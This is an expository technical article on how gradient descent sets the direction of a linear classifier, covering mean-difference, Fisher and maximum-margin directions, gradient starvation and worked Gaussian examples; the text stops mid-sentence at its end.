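# Simplicity bias and feature alignment: how gradient descent sets the direction of a linear classifier

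## What does it mean for a direction to be the most discriminative?

A linear classifier, or linear readout, sorts inputs into two classes with a weighted sum. The input is a vector x, the weights are a vector w of the same length, and the sign of the inner product w·x gives the predicted class. Logistic regression works this way, as do the linear probes that AI researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to see whether the network represents some property of its input, such as whether a sentence is true. The weights usually come from gradient descent, which starts from some w and changes it in small steps that lower a measure of error on labelled examples.

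Call a direction in input space a feature if the coordinate along it carries information about the label. When several features are useful, a linear readout trained from zero by gradient descent tends to align with one dominant feature first and learn the others more slowly. This is the linear case of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to rely on simple features. It matters because the dominant feature may be misleading. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of telling water birds from land birds, where water in the background is an easy cue that fails when a water bird stands on land.

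Describing the dominant feature as the "most discriminative" one is ambiguous. The phrase has at least three precise meanings, which can give directions that are far apart on the same data.

### Labels, margins and the loss

Let the label y be +1 or −1. Multiplying each input by its own label gives the label-signed input z = yx, which folds the two classes into a single cloud of points. The readout classifies an example correctly when w·z is positive. The number m = w·z is the example's margin: its score, counted in favour of the true label. (An offset term would complicate all this slightly. Authors in this area often centre the data so that they can do without one.)

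The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e^(−m)). It is about 3.05 at a margin of −3, 0.69 at a margin of zero and 0.05 at a margin of 3, and it never quite reaches zero. Training lowers the average of this loss over the examples. Differentiating it gives the gradient descent step: with step size s, the new weight vector is

w + s · (average over examples of z / (1 + e^m)).

Each example pulls w towards its own label-signed input with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m), the residual weight, where m is the example's margin. This weight is one half at margin 0 and about 0.05 at margin 3. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the same gradient as the prediction error scaled by the input, and points out that a large input vector enlarges the gradient further. A coordinate with large values therefore moves the weights more than a coordinate with small values, even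 when the small values predict the label more reliably.

Theorists mostly prefer gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which w follows dw/dt = −∇L(w), where L is the average loss. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that they prefer it because it is often easier to analyse.

Data are linearly separable when some w gives every training example a positive margin. The loss then has no minimum at any finite w. As Vardi explains, scaling up a separating w without limit drives the loss to zero, and infinitely many directions may have this property. The loss alone therefore does not determine a direction, and the one training reaches depends on the path gradient descent takes.

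It therefore helps to split w into its length and its direction. In *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, Bao (2026) writes w = r·u, where r is the length and u is a unit vector, and derives a separate equation of motion for each. Length affects only confidence. In logistic regression, a score of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of the positive class, and tripling w raises this to 95% without changing any predicted labels. The direction u determines which side of the boundary a point falls on, so "most discriminative" has to describe u.

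### Three candidates

According to *Kernel-Based Testing for Single-Cell Differential Analysis* (2023), a direction is discriminant if the observations projected onto it do not overlap and lie far from each other. A direction can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

The mean-difference direction takes into account only the distance between the classes, not their spread. It is the direction of the average label-signed input μ, which for balanced classes is half the difference between the two class means. Among all vectors u of length one, the one pointing in the direction of μ gives the largest average margin u·μ. The direction depends only on μ, so if the class means stay fixed, it is the same whether the classes are tightly clustered or overlap, and whether or not their coordinates are correlated.

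Fisher's direction brings in the spread. In 1936, as Zhang (2026), in *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination*, recounts, the statistician Ronald Fisher asked which linear function of several measurements maximises the difference between group means relative to the standard deviation within groups. With Σ for the within-class covariance matrix, the quantity to maximise is

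w·μ / √(wᵀΣw).

The ratio can be maximized by substituting v = Σ^(1/2)w, which amounts to whitening the data. In the new coordinates, the spread within a class is one in every direction. The ratio becomes v·(Σ^(−1/2)μ) / |v|, which is largest when v is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)μ. Since w = Σ^(−1/2)v, w is then proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. So the Fisher direction is the mean-difference direction of the whitened data. Zhang stresses that the derivation needs only finite means and variances and an invertible covariance matrix. The data need not be Gaussian. The derivation determines the direction of w but not its length.

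The Fisher direction depends only on means and covariances, so neither the shape of the tails nor any individual point affects it. If the two classes have different covariances, the best possible boundary is generally curved, and the Fisher direction is at most the best linear one. A practical weakness is that Σ must be estimated from data. Zhang gives a formula, valid for Gaussian classes with a common covariance, for how much the naive estimate exaggerates the separation. For example, with 50 examples per class, 20 coordinates, and two identical classes, the estimated squared distance between the classes, in units of the spread, averages about 1.02, although the true distance is zero.

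The maximum-margin direction is the unit vector u that makes the smallest margin u·z in the training set as large as possible. This largest value is the dataset margin. Most authors, Bao included, write the problem as a search for the shortest w with w·z ≥ 1 for every example. Both versions give the same direction. If the smallest margin of w is exactly 1, its length is one divided by the smallest margin of its direction, so the shortest w points in the maximum-margin direction. This direction exists only for separable data. It depends on the examples closest to the boundary, and points further out could move a long way without changing it.

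In high dimensions, the maximum-margin direction can depend on all of the training data rather than only a few points. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) prove in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* that, with high probability, every training point is equally close to the boundary when there are many more coordinates than examples (roughly, more than ten times n log n coordinates for n examples) and the distance between the means meets a further condition.

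### Two Gaussian classes on which they disagree

Suppose two equally common classes in the plane have means (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Within each class, the two coordinates are independent Gaussians with standard deviations 3 and 0.5, respectively.

The gap between the means is larger on the first coordinate, where each mean lies 3 from zero, than on the second, where each lies 1 from zero. Relative to the spread, however, the gap is larger on the second coordinate. Dividing each mean's distance from zero by the spread gives 3/3 = 1 on the first coordinate and 1/0.5 = 2 on the second.

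Wang and Thrampoulidis analyse data of this kind and prove a lemma that gives the error of any linear readout. The margin w·z has a normal distribution with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw, and the readout is wrong when the margin is negative. The accuracy is therefore Φ(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Φ is increasing and its argument is again Fisher's ratio, so the Fisher direction is the most accurate linear direction for such classes.

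The mean-difference direction is w = (3, 1). Its mean margin is 3·3 + 1·1 = 10 and its variance is 9·3² + 0.25·1² = 81.25, so the standard deviation is 9.01 and the ratio of mean margin to standard deviation is 1.11. The Fisher direction divides each component of the mean by its variance, giving w = (3/9, 1/0.25) = (1/3, 4). Its mean margin is 1 + 4 = 5, its variance is 9·(1/9) + 0.25·16 = 5, and the ratio is √5, or 2.24.

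| Direction | Weights | Angle from the first axis | Gap over spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate alone | (1, 0) | 0° | 1.00 | 84.1% |
| Mean difference | (3, 1) | 18° | 1.11 | 86.6% |
| Fisher | (1/3, 4) | 85° | 2.24 | 98.7% |
| Second coordinate alone | (0, 1) | 90° | 2.00 | 97.7% |

The mean-difference readout makes about ten times as many errors as the Fisher readout. It does worse even than a readout that discards the first coordinate, because that coordinate contributes 81 of the mean-difference readout's 81.25 units of variance. Gradient descent from zero nevertheless starts along the mean-difference direction and turns towards the Fisher direction only later.

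The maximum-margin direction is missing from the table because Gaussian classes overlap, so no readout separates the whole population. It is defined for a finite sample that can be separated. Consider a sample with the same means and variances, where the positive class has four points, each one standard deviation from its mean on each coordinate: (0, 0.5), (0, 1.5), (6, 0.5) and (6, 1.5). The negative class consists of the negatives of these points. The mean-difference and Fisher directions are the same as before, and both separate the sample. The point (0, 0.5) is closest to the origin, and the maximum-margin direction is (0, 1), at 90 degrees, with a dataset margin of 0.5. The smallest margin is nearly as large for the Fisher direction, at 0.498, but only 0.158 for the mean-difference direction.

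If the point (6, 1.5) moves out to (60, 1.5), and its mirror image moves to match, the maximum-margin direction does not change. The mean-difference direction falls from 18 degrees to about 3.5 degrees, because two extreme points out of eight now dominate the averages.

Logistic regression can find the Fisher direction or the maximum-margin direction, depending on the data. For balanced Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, its best-fitting direction is Fisher's, a classical result that *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) relies on. In the example, the true log-odds of the positive class are (2/3)x₁ + 8x₂, so the best-fitting weight vector points in the Fisher direction and has a finite length. In Zhang's simulations, the logistic regression direction no longer matches Fisher's when the covariances differ or one class is much more common.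 On separable data, the weight vector grows without limit and its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction.

One might also want a direction to describe how a model represents a feature, as well as to classify accurately. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for the direction along which a language model represents whether a statement is true. If a second, irrelevant feature lies at an oblique angle to the truth direction, a good classifier tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. This improves the boundary but makes the direction a worse description of the feature. The mean difference does not have this tilt. They added each direction to the model's internal activations and measured how far this made the model treat false statements as true, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full success. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions learned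 from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55. The direction that performs worse in the table above can therefore be better for this purpose.

### What authors have meant by "simple"

Simplicity bias has no single definition either, and some of the disagreement in the literature is about what the term means. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, complain that even "feature" lacks a rigorous meaning. They define a network as biased towards simplicity if its output depends almost entirely on a projection of the input onto a few dimensions, even though a separate model could classify accurately from the remaining dimensions. Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, use "simple" to mean linear.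 They prove that on symmetric, separable data, the two-layer network with the largest possible margin computes a linear classifier.

Other measures are less geometric. Marty and colleagues add the bits needed to describe the model to the bits needed to describe the labels given the model, so the favoured solution changes as the amount of data grows. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures the share of a model's sensitivity that falls on low-frequency content, meaning gradual changes across the image.

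Two of these senses don't distinguish one linear readout from another, because every linear readout is linear and depends on a single dimension of the input, the one along w. Readouts do differ in how much the data vary along that dimension. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They measure the simplicity of w by the Rayleigh quotient, wᵀCw / wᵀw, where C is the covariance of all the inputs, both classes together. This is the variance of the data along w. In the Gaussian example, it is 18.1 for the mean-difference direction, close to the maximum of 18.5, and 1.9 for the Fisher direction. The mean-difference readout is therefore almost ten times as simple by this measure, although it is less accurate.

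It is odd to call a large-variance feature simple, though, because variance depends on the units. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the general point that the complexity of an individual model is relative to a choice of language, and that the choice of parametrisation is itself part of the bias. In the example, if we record the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, its class means become ±10 and its variance 25. The Fisher readout classifies exactly as before, but the mean-difference direction moves to 73 degrees from the first axis, and its accuracy rises from 86.6% to 98.4%. The second coordinate now has the larger variance as well, so the change of units alone has made the reliable feature the "simple" one.

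## Which way does the weight vector point in the first steps?

Start the readout at w = 0. Every example then has margin zero, so every residual weight is 1/2 and all examples pull equally hard. A first step of size s takes w to

w = (s/2) · z̄,

where z̄ is the average label-signed input (μ, for balanced classes). The first step is therefore exactly along the mean-difference direction, for any data and any step size.

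The weight on a single feature x_j therefore starts to grow at half the average of y·x_j. If the classes are equally common, or if the feature has mean zero, that average is the covariance of the feature with the label. For a feature that takes the values +a and −a and has the label's sign in a fraction q of the examples, the average is a(2q − 1), so it increases with both the feature's scale and its reliability. A feature with values ±3 that agrees with the label 80% of the time gives 1.8, and a feature with values ±1 that always agrees gives 1. The weight on the less reliable feature therefore starts growing 1.8 times as fast. The score multiplies each weight by the feature's value, so the size of a feature's early contribution is proportional to a²(2q − 1), and the less reliable feature contributes 5.4 times as much as the perfect one.

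The condition about means matters in practice. If 90% of the labels are +1 and the rest are −1, the average label is 0.8. For a feature with an average value of 5, the average of y·x_j then includes 5 × 0.8 = 4, even when the feature is unrelated to the label.

### A linear equation for the next steps

After the first step the margins differ from one another, and so do the residual weights. While margins are small,

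1/(1 + e^m) ≈ 1/2 − m/4,

and the first neglected term is m³/48. Putting this into gradient flow gives

dw/dt = z̄/2 − Mw/4.

Here M is the average of xxᵀ, the second-moment matrix of the inputs (the labels drop out because y² = 1), and t is the number of steps times the step size. The equation is linear, and its solution from w = 0 is

w(t) = 2M⁻¹(I − exp(−Mt/4)) z̄.

Least-squares regression follows a path of the same form. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives its gradient flow from zero as (XᵀX)⁺(I − exp(−tXᵀX/n))Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the n inputs and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is defined even when XᵀX has no inverse. Replacing y by 2y and t by t/4 turns this formula into the one above, so logistic regression begins as a least-squares fit to targets of +2 and −2, run at a quarter of the speed. Ali and colleagues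 also bound the gap between gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent. Over a fixed training time, the bound is proportional to the step size, so the continuous formula approximates gradient descent well when the steps are small.

M is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors, and the equation splits into a separate one for each. Take a unit eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, and let c = v·z̄ be the covariance of that direction with the label. The component of w along v is

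(2c/λ)(1 − e^(−λt/4)).

For small t this is approximately ct/2, so the eigenvalue λ doesn't affect the initial speed. It determines when growth levels off and at what weight. The component approaches 2c/λ and has covered 63% of the distance by t = 4/λ, its time constant. Since λ is the mean square of the inputs along v, the component along a high-variance direction levels off much sooner than one along a low-variance direction, and at a smaller weight relative to its covariance with the label.

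The weight vector also cannot grow quickly at first along a low-variance direction. The label has size one, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |c| ≤ √λ. With λ = 0.01, the starting speed c/2 is at most 0.05, however well the direction predicts the label.

"Learning speed" can mean how quickly a component covers a given fraction of the distance to its final value, or how fast the weight itself grows at the start. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) analyses a shallow linear network and finds that each eigenvector's component learns independently of the others, at a speed in the first sense that depends only on the eigenvalue. Speed in the second sense also depends on c. The independence holds for the eigenvectors of M, not for the measured features, which are usually correlated once the two classes are pooled.

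### The path in the two-Gaussian example

For the two Gaussian classes with means ±(3, 1) and standard deviations 3 and 0.5, the second-moment matrix M is Σ + μμᵀ, where Σ is the within-class covariance. Its rows are (18, 3) and (3, 1.25), and its eigenvectors lie at about 10 and 100 degrees from the first axis.

| | Eigenvector at 10° | Eigenvector at 100° |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue λ | 18.5 | 0.73 |
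| Covariance with the label, c | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Starting speed, c/2 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| Time constant, 4/λ | 0.22 | 5.5 |
| Final weight, 2c/λ | 0.34 | 1.29 |

The first component initially grows more than six times as fast as the second and nearly reaches its final value by t = 1. The second ends up almost four times as large but takes 25 times as long. With a step size of 0.01, the two time constants are about 22 steps and 550 steps. So w leaves the origin at 18 degrees, along the mean difference, and then turns upwards as the slow component grows.

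The weight vector turns towards the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹μ. At the end of the linearised path, Mw = 2μ. Since M = Σ + μμᵀ, this means Σw = (2 − μ·w)μ, so w is a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ. This derivation uses only means and covariances, so it holds for any balanced classes with opposite means, Gaussian or not. In the example, the path ends at (1/9, 4/3), an angle of 85 degrees.

The approximation is close at a margin of 1, where it gives a residual weight of 0.25 and the true value is 0.27. At a margin of 2 it gives zero, while the true value is 0.12, and beyond that it turns negative. The linearised equation therefore pushes w back when an example's margin exceeds 2, as least squares does for examples too far on the correct side, whereas the logistic loss never does.

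For Gaussian classes there is an exact equation to compare with. Integration by parts (Stein's lemma) turns the average pull on w into

dw/dt = aμ − bΣw,

where a is the average residual weight and b is the average of q(1 − q), with q the residual weight of an example. Both are positive. They start at 1/2 and 1/4 and change as the margins change. The first term always pushes along the mean difference. The second is a brake proportional to the within-class variance, 36 times as strong on the first coordinate of the example as on the second. Solving this equation numerically gives the following path.

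| Time t | Angle, linearised | Angle, exact equation | Accuracy, exact equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 18° | 18° | 87% |
| 0.2 | 23° | 22° | 87% |
| 1 | 43° | 33° | 89% |
| 5 | 76° | 60° | 94% |
| limit | 85° | 85° | 99% |

The linearised and exact paths agree up to about the first time constant, when the average margin is around 0.7. After that the linearised path turns too quickly. Most of the error is in the first coordinate, which spreads the margins widely and so is most affected by the spurious backward push. At t = 5 its weight is 0.20 on the linearised path and 0.53 on the exact one, while the second coordinate's weight is 0.82 and 0.93 respectively. The linearised solution correctly gives the starting direction, which way the vector turns and (for these classes) the final direction, but its timing is unreliable once margins pass about 1, and its final weight vector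 is only a sixth as long as the exact one.

The linear equation is much more accurate for weakly separated classes. Let D = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ be the squared Fisher ratio, which is 5 in the example. The average margin at the end of the linearised path is 2D/(1 + D), or 1.67 here. With D = 0.1 it would be 0.18, small enough for the linear equation to describe training well from start to finish.

### When the direction never changes, and where it settles

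Under the exact equation, a weight vector that starts at zero never turns if μ is an eigenvector of Σ. The simplest case is Σ = σ²I, where the equation becomes dw/dt = aμ − bσ²w. Here w begins along μ and both terms stay parallel to μ, so only the length of w changes. The mean-difference and Fisher directions are the same in this case. This holds for the population covariance, but a finite sample has an uneven covariance by chance, so w will drift towards a direction that depends on the sample.

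For general Σ, gradient descent stops where aμ = bΣw, so w is again a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) prove a stronger version as a lemma for their early-stopping results. Even when each label is flipped with some probability p below one half, the population logistic loss has exactly one minimiser, ρΣ⁻¹μ, for some 0 < ρ ≤ 2.

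The proof starts by writing any weight vector as ρΣ⁻¹μ + u, with u perpendicular to μ. The score from u has mean zero and is statistically independent of the score from Σ⁻¹μ, so it only adds noise. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this noise can only raise the average loss. The best u is therefore zero, which leaves only the length, set by ρ, to find. Without label flips, ρ is exactly 2, which gives the true log-odds.

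Random label flips shorten the minimiser but do not change its direction. The same is true of the first steps, because flipping labels with probability p multiplies z̄ by 1 − 2p and leaves M unchanged. The linearised path therefore passes through the same directions at the same times, with shorter weight vectors, so random label noise does not turn w toward one feature over another. However, the lemma applies to unlimited data, not to a finite separable sample, where the loss has no minimiser.

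### The turn in simulations

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found the same order of events for a single neuron with a sigmoid output and squared loss. They expand its gradient flow in powers of w. The lowest order gives the difference of the class means and the next gives the Fisher direction. The second-order term adds no new statistics, and the third brings in fourth-order statistics that vanish for Gaussian classes. (The logistic expansion behaves alike: it has no quadratic term, and m³/48 involves fourth moments.)

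They then trained the neuron by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Each step used one new example. The two classes filled two rectangles in the plane, and all other coordinates were pure noise. The weight vector first lined up with the mean difference, then moved towards the Fisher direction, and finally went past it towards the direction that separates the rectangles perfectly.

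A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. Refinetti and colleagues trained the same neuron on two Gaussian imitations of the data, one with the correct class means and round classes, the other with the correct means and covariances, and tested all three neurons on the rectangles. At first the test errors were identical, so the neuron trained on the real data was using only the means. The neuron trained on round classes then stopped at the mean difference. The other two had matching test errors for a while longer, until the one trained on the second imitation settled at the Fisher direction.

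*Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi, 2025) derives the limiting equations for high-dimensional logistic regression trained by SGD that uses each example once. The first step points along a single noisy example, and alignment with the mean difference builds up over roughly as many examples as there are dimensions (1,000 in the paper's simulations). In one of the paper's models, each class has variance either 0 or 1 in every direction, and the means differ in some directions where both classes have variance 0. A classifier that used only those directions would make no errors.

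They observed two stages. The weights first aligned with the mean difference, about as fast as they do for round classes, and then turned much more slowly towards the part of the mean difference that lies in the noiseless directions. When those directions hold a quarter of the squared length of μ, the final direction is 60 degrees from the mean difference, and the angle between the weights and that final direction shrinks only like one over the logarithm of the number of examples. Their proof of these rates assumes something about the residual weights that they support numerically but do not prove. One would expect the slow second stage from the time constants, but when the variance is exactly zero, the weights keep growing and the linearised equation no longer describes them.

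### A run that starts on the wrong feature

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the early direction is misleading, rather than merely inferior as in the two-Gaussian example. The data form two round Gaussian clusters with opposite centres. A separate linear rule, not cluster membership, determines each point's label, and the clusters only tend to fall on different sides of that rule's boundary. The line joining the two centres, called the shift, is therefore a spurious feature.

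They train a linear model by online SGD on the squared loss. Because the residual is linear in w, they can solve the equations for the whole of training without a small-margin approximation. The overlap of w with the shift settles on a timescale of 1/(η(v + Δ)), and its overlap with the true rule settles on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, v is the squared distance from the origin to each cluster centre, and Δ is the variance within the clusters. These are the time constants from the eigenvector picture, since the inputs have second moment v + Δ along the shift and Δ in every other direction.

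The plotted run uses v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The timescales are then 0.12 and 20, which differ by a factor of 161. One unit of time is as many examples as there are dimensions. The shift classifies 90% of the examples correctly, but this accuracy implies that the cosine between the shift and the true rule's weight vector is only about 0.10, so the two are almost perpendicular.

Jain and colleagues report that w first aligns almost perfectly with the shift and later aligns nearly perfectly with the true rule. Their equations of motion imply that, from a start at zero, the component along the shift grows about seven times as fast as the component along the true rule, and the initial direction is within about two degrees of the shift. Without the noise from single-example steps, the component along the shift ends at about 0.20 and the component perpendicular to it at about 1.1. A model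 stopped at t = 1 would look well trained, with around 90% accuracy, but would have learned almost nothing except which cluster a point is in.

The recovery depends on a continuing supply of fresh examples, a single linear rule that is correct everywhere, and a squared loss that keeps penalising the 10% of cases where the shift fails. The logistic loss complicates this because an example's residual weight shrinks as its margin grows.

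The same equations apply to groups of examples as well as to features. Jain and colleagues also put both clusters at the origin and give them slightly different true rules. The error then falls faster at first in the group with the larger variance, whatever its share of the data. For small learning rates, w ends up closer to the rule of the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation. The error can therefore fall faster at first in a small group with large inputs, even if w ends up closer to the other group's rule. Jain and colleagues reproduced this reversal in a two-layer network trained to detect rotated handwritten digits. One group made up 10% of the data, but its pixel values had five times the scale of the other group's. The network favoured this group early in training and the larger group at the end.

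### Starting somewhere other than zero

If training starts from weights w₀, the linearised solution gains the term exp(−Mt/4)w₀. The influence of the initial weights therefore fades at the same rates as the features are learned: quickly along high-variance directions, slowly along low-variance ones, and never along a direction in which every input has zero component. The solutions of Jain and colleagues contain terms of the same kind.

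Starting from small random weights only delays the weight vector's alignment with z̄. In 1,000 coordinates, weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 form a vector of length about 0.32. If z̄ has length 3.16, as in the two-Gaussian example, gradient descent adds a component of that size along z̄ in roughly 0.2 units of time. Refinetti and colleagues started their neuron with random weights of variance 1, and it still aligned with the mean difference first.

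When the initial weight vector w is long, it turns more slowly for a given pull, because Bao's equation for its direction contains a factor of one over its length. The pull also changes, because the residual weights are no longer 1/2. Xiao and Jia (2026), in *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, study this case for separable data, motivated by models already trained on another task. Examples on the wrong side of the boundary have residual weights near 1 and those on the right side have weights near 0, so the first movement approximately follows the sum of the misclassified label-signed inputs.

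In a worked case with two equally weighted examples, z₁ = (2, 0) and z₂ = (1, 2), w starts in the direction (−1, −1/5), which misclassifies both. At first w moves along (3, 2), the mean-difference direction, because both examples contribute fully to the gradient. Halfway through this correction, z₂ reaches margin zero and stops contributing, so w moves along z₁ alone until no example is misclassified. If w had started in a direction that misclassified only z₁, it would have moved along z₁ from the first step, at an angle of 34 degrees to the mean difference.

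## Why does learning one feature slow the learning of others?

All coordinates contribute to an example's margin, m, and the example's contribution to the gradient for each coordinate is multiplied by the same residual weight, 1/(1 + e^m). Once one feature has raised the margin from 0 to 3, this weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, which shrinks the example's contribution to the gradient even for features that added nothing to the margin.

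Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. A starved feature would grow faster if the other feature were absent. The slow component in the linearised two-Gaussian example would not, because its own small eigenvalue made it slow.

### A case with an exact solution

Suppose every label-signed input equals (3, 1), so every positive example is the point (3, 1) and every negative example is (−3, −1). Both coordinates predict the label perfectly, and the first has three times the scale. Every pull on w has the direction (3, 1), so w stays on that line and equals (m/10)·(3, 1), where 10 is the squared length of the input. The margin therefore follows

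dm/dt = 10/(1 + e^m).

Multiplying through by 1 + e^m and integrating from m = 0 gives

m + e^m − 1 = 10t.

If the weak coordinate were the only one, every label-signed input would be 1, so the weight would equal the margin. The same steps would then give m + e^m − 1 = t. Solving both equations numerically gives the following weights.

| Time t | Strong weight | Weak weight | Weak weight if alone | Weak weight as a share of training alone |
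|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 49% |
| 10 | 1.37 | 0.46 | 2.18 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.07 | 0.69 | 4.57 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.92 | 6.90 | 13% |

In both runs, the weak weight initially grows at a rate of 1/2. By t = 10, the joint run has a margin of 4.57 and a residual weight of about 0.01, while the weak coordinate alone would still have a residual weight of 0.10. Joint training also slows the strong coordinate, but much less. At t = 10, its weight is 92% of the 1.49 it would have reached alone, while the weak coordinate's weight is only 21% of what it would have reached alone.

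The ratio of the two weights nevertheless stays at 3 to 1, so w always points 18 degrees from the first axis. Starvation slows the growth of w without changing its direction. On inputs like the training data, the slower growth of the weak weight does not change the predicted labels. It does lower confidence on an unusual input such as (0, 1), where the strong coordinate is zero. At t = 10, the joint readout gives this input a 61% probability of being in the positive class, while the readout trained on the weak coordinate alone gives it 90%.

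The direction of w changes only if examples that pull in different directions come to have different residual weights, or at least stop balancing one another as w grows, and neither can happen when the examples are identical.

### The same competition under squared loss

Squared loss, (1 − m)²/2, gives almost the same outcome as logistic loss, so the weak coordinate's small weight is not specific to logistic loss. Under squared loss, each example pulls with a strength of 1 − m. The weak weight is (1 − e^(−10t))/10 in the joint run and 1 − e^(−t) when trained alone, so it ends at 0.1 instead of 1.

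For any loss that depends only on the margin, training both coordinates together makes the margin follow the same path as when the weak coordinate trains alone, but ten times as fast. The weak weight is a tenth of the joint margin, so at time t it is one tenth of the solo weight at time 10t. Under squared loss the solo weight levels off. Under logistic loss it grows like log t, and log(10t)/log t tends to 1. The ratio of joint to solo weight therefore tends to 0.1 in both cases, though very slowly under logistic loss. In general the limit is the weak coordinate's share of the squared length of the input, here 1/(9 + 1).

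Psychologists described this kind of competition in animal learning long before anyone studied it in neural networks. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, the cues present on a trial jointly predict an outcome, and the error in that prediction changes each cue's strength. *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions* (2020) describes this rule as effectively identical to Widrow and Hoff's 1960 rule, which performs gradient descent on squared error one example at a time.

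The exact (3, 1) case corresponds to what psychologists call overshadowing. In the simulations of *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024), two cues trained together each ended up weaker than when trained alone, but their combined strength reached the full association. The simulations represent a more noticeable cue by multiplying its input by 1.2. In a plain linear model trained from zero on squared loss, two cues that always occur together contribute in proportion to their squared scales, so the factor of 1.2 alone would give the more noticeable cue 59% of the final prediction.

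A learner trained on one cue may learn almost nothing about a second cue added later, an effect known as blocking. According to *PALMS* (2026), the most common explanation is again the shared error term. The first cue already predicts the outcome, so little error remains to drive learning about the second.

The two losses give different results if the strong coordinate of the (3, 1) case trains alone for 10 units of time before the weak one is added. Under squared loss, the residual is practically zero by then, so the weak weight stays at zero. Under logistic loss, the margin is 4.46 when the weak coordinate is added. After another 10 units of time, the weak weight has reached 0.076 and is still growing. It would have reached 0.46 in the same time if both coordinates had started together.

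### What the logistic loss adds

Features that always occur together can thus compete under other losses too. Cross-entropy (another name for the logistic loss) is special because it makes even uncorrelated features compete.

Suppose two examples have label-signed inputs (0.8s, −1.2) and (0.6s, 1.6), where s sets the scale of the first coordinate. The first coordinate supports the correct label on both examples. The second coordinate supports the wrong label on the first example and the correct label on the second. The products of the two coordinates, −0.96s and 0.96s, sum to zero, so the second-moment matrix is diagonal and its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on data with this structure, varying s from 2 to 6.

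The comparison requires training to have a finite end point, so we add weight decay, a penalty of half the squared length of w, to the summed loss. Solving for the minimum gives the following.

| Scale s | Second weight, squared loss | Second weight, logistic loss | Residual weights, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.26 and 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.11 and 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.06 and 0.09 |

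The second coordinate is the same in every row. Under squared loss, its weight is also the same across rows at any given point in training, including the end. Under logistic loss, its weight falls by a quarter as the first coordinate grows stronger.

The coordinates share a residual under both losses, so sharing alone cannot explain the difference. Under squared loss, the first coordinate lowers an example's residual by w₁z₁. This changes the pull on the second weight by −w₁ times the average of z₁z₂, which is zero when the coordinates are uncorrelated. The upward pull from examples the second coordinate gets right and the downward pull from examples it gets wrong shrink by the same amount, so the changes cancel. They no longer cancel under logistic loss because its residual is a curved function of the margin.

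The linear approximation for early training leaves out this curvature, so the eigenvector components evolve independently in it. In the full dynamics, the components become coupled only as the margins grow large enough for the curvature to matter.

Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that a lack of gradient starvation explains the reported robustness of models trained on squared loss. They have in mind that these models learn perpendicular directions independently. That would not help with a shortcut that accompanies the reliable feature in nearly every training example, because squared loss also starves a correlated feature, as the (3, 1) case shows.

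### A common feature and a rare one

Tachet des Combes and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Every example of one class contains feature x₁, and a fraction f of them also contains feature x₂. Examples of the other class contain neither, so the presence of either feature is enough to identify the class.

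They assume that examples within a class have positive inner products, that examples from different classes do not, and that at the start no hidden unit responds to both classes. Under these assumptions, each class trains its own hidden units. Let α and β be the amounts of x₁ and x₂ in the weights of such a unit, and let v be the unit's output weight. Gradient flow then gives

dα/dt = f·v/(1 + e^(v(α+β))) + (1 − f)·v/(1 + e^(vα)),

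dβ/dt = f·v/(1 + e^(v(α+β))).

The rare feature receives gradient only from examples that contain both features, where α already raises the margin. The common feature also receives gradient from examples that lack x₂, which have larger residual weights.

The theorem concerns the moment when every example of the class has reached a confidence of at least 1 − δ. An input containing only x₂ then gets a confidence of at most

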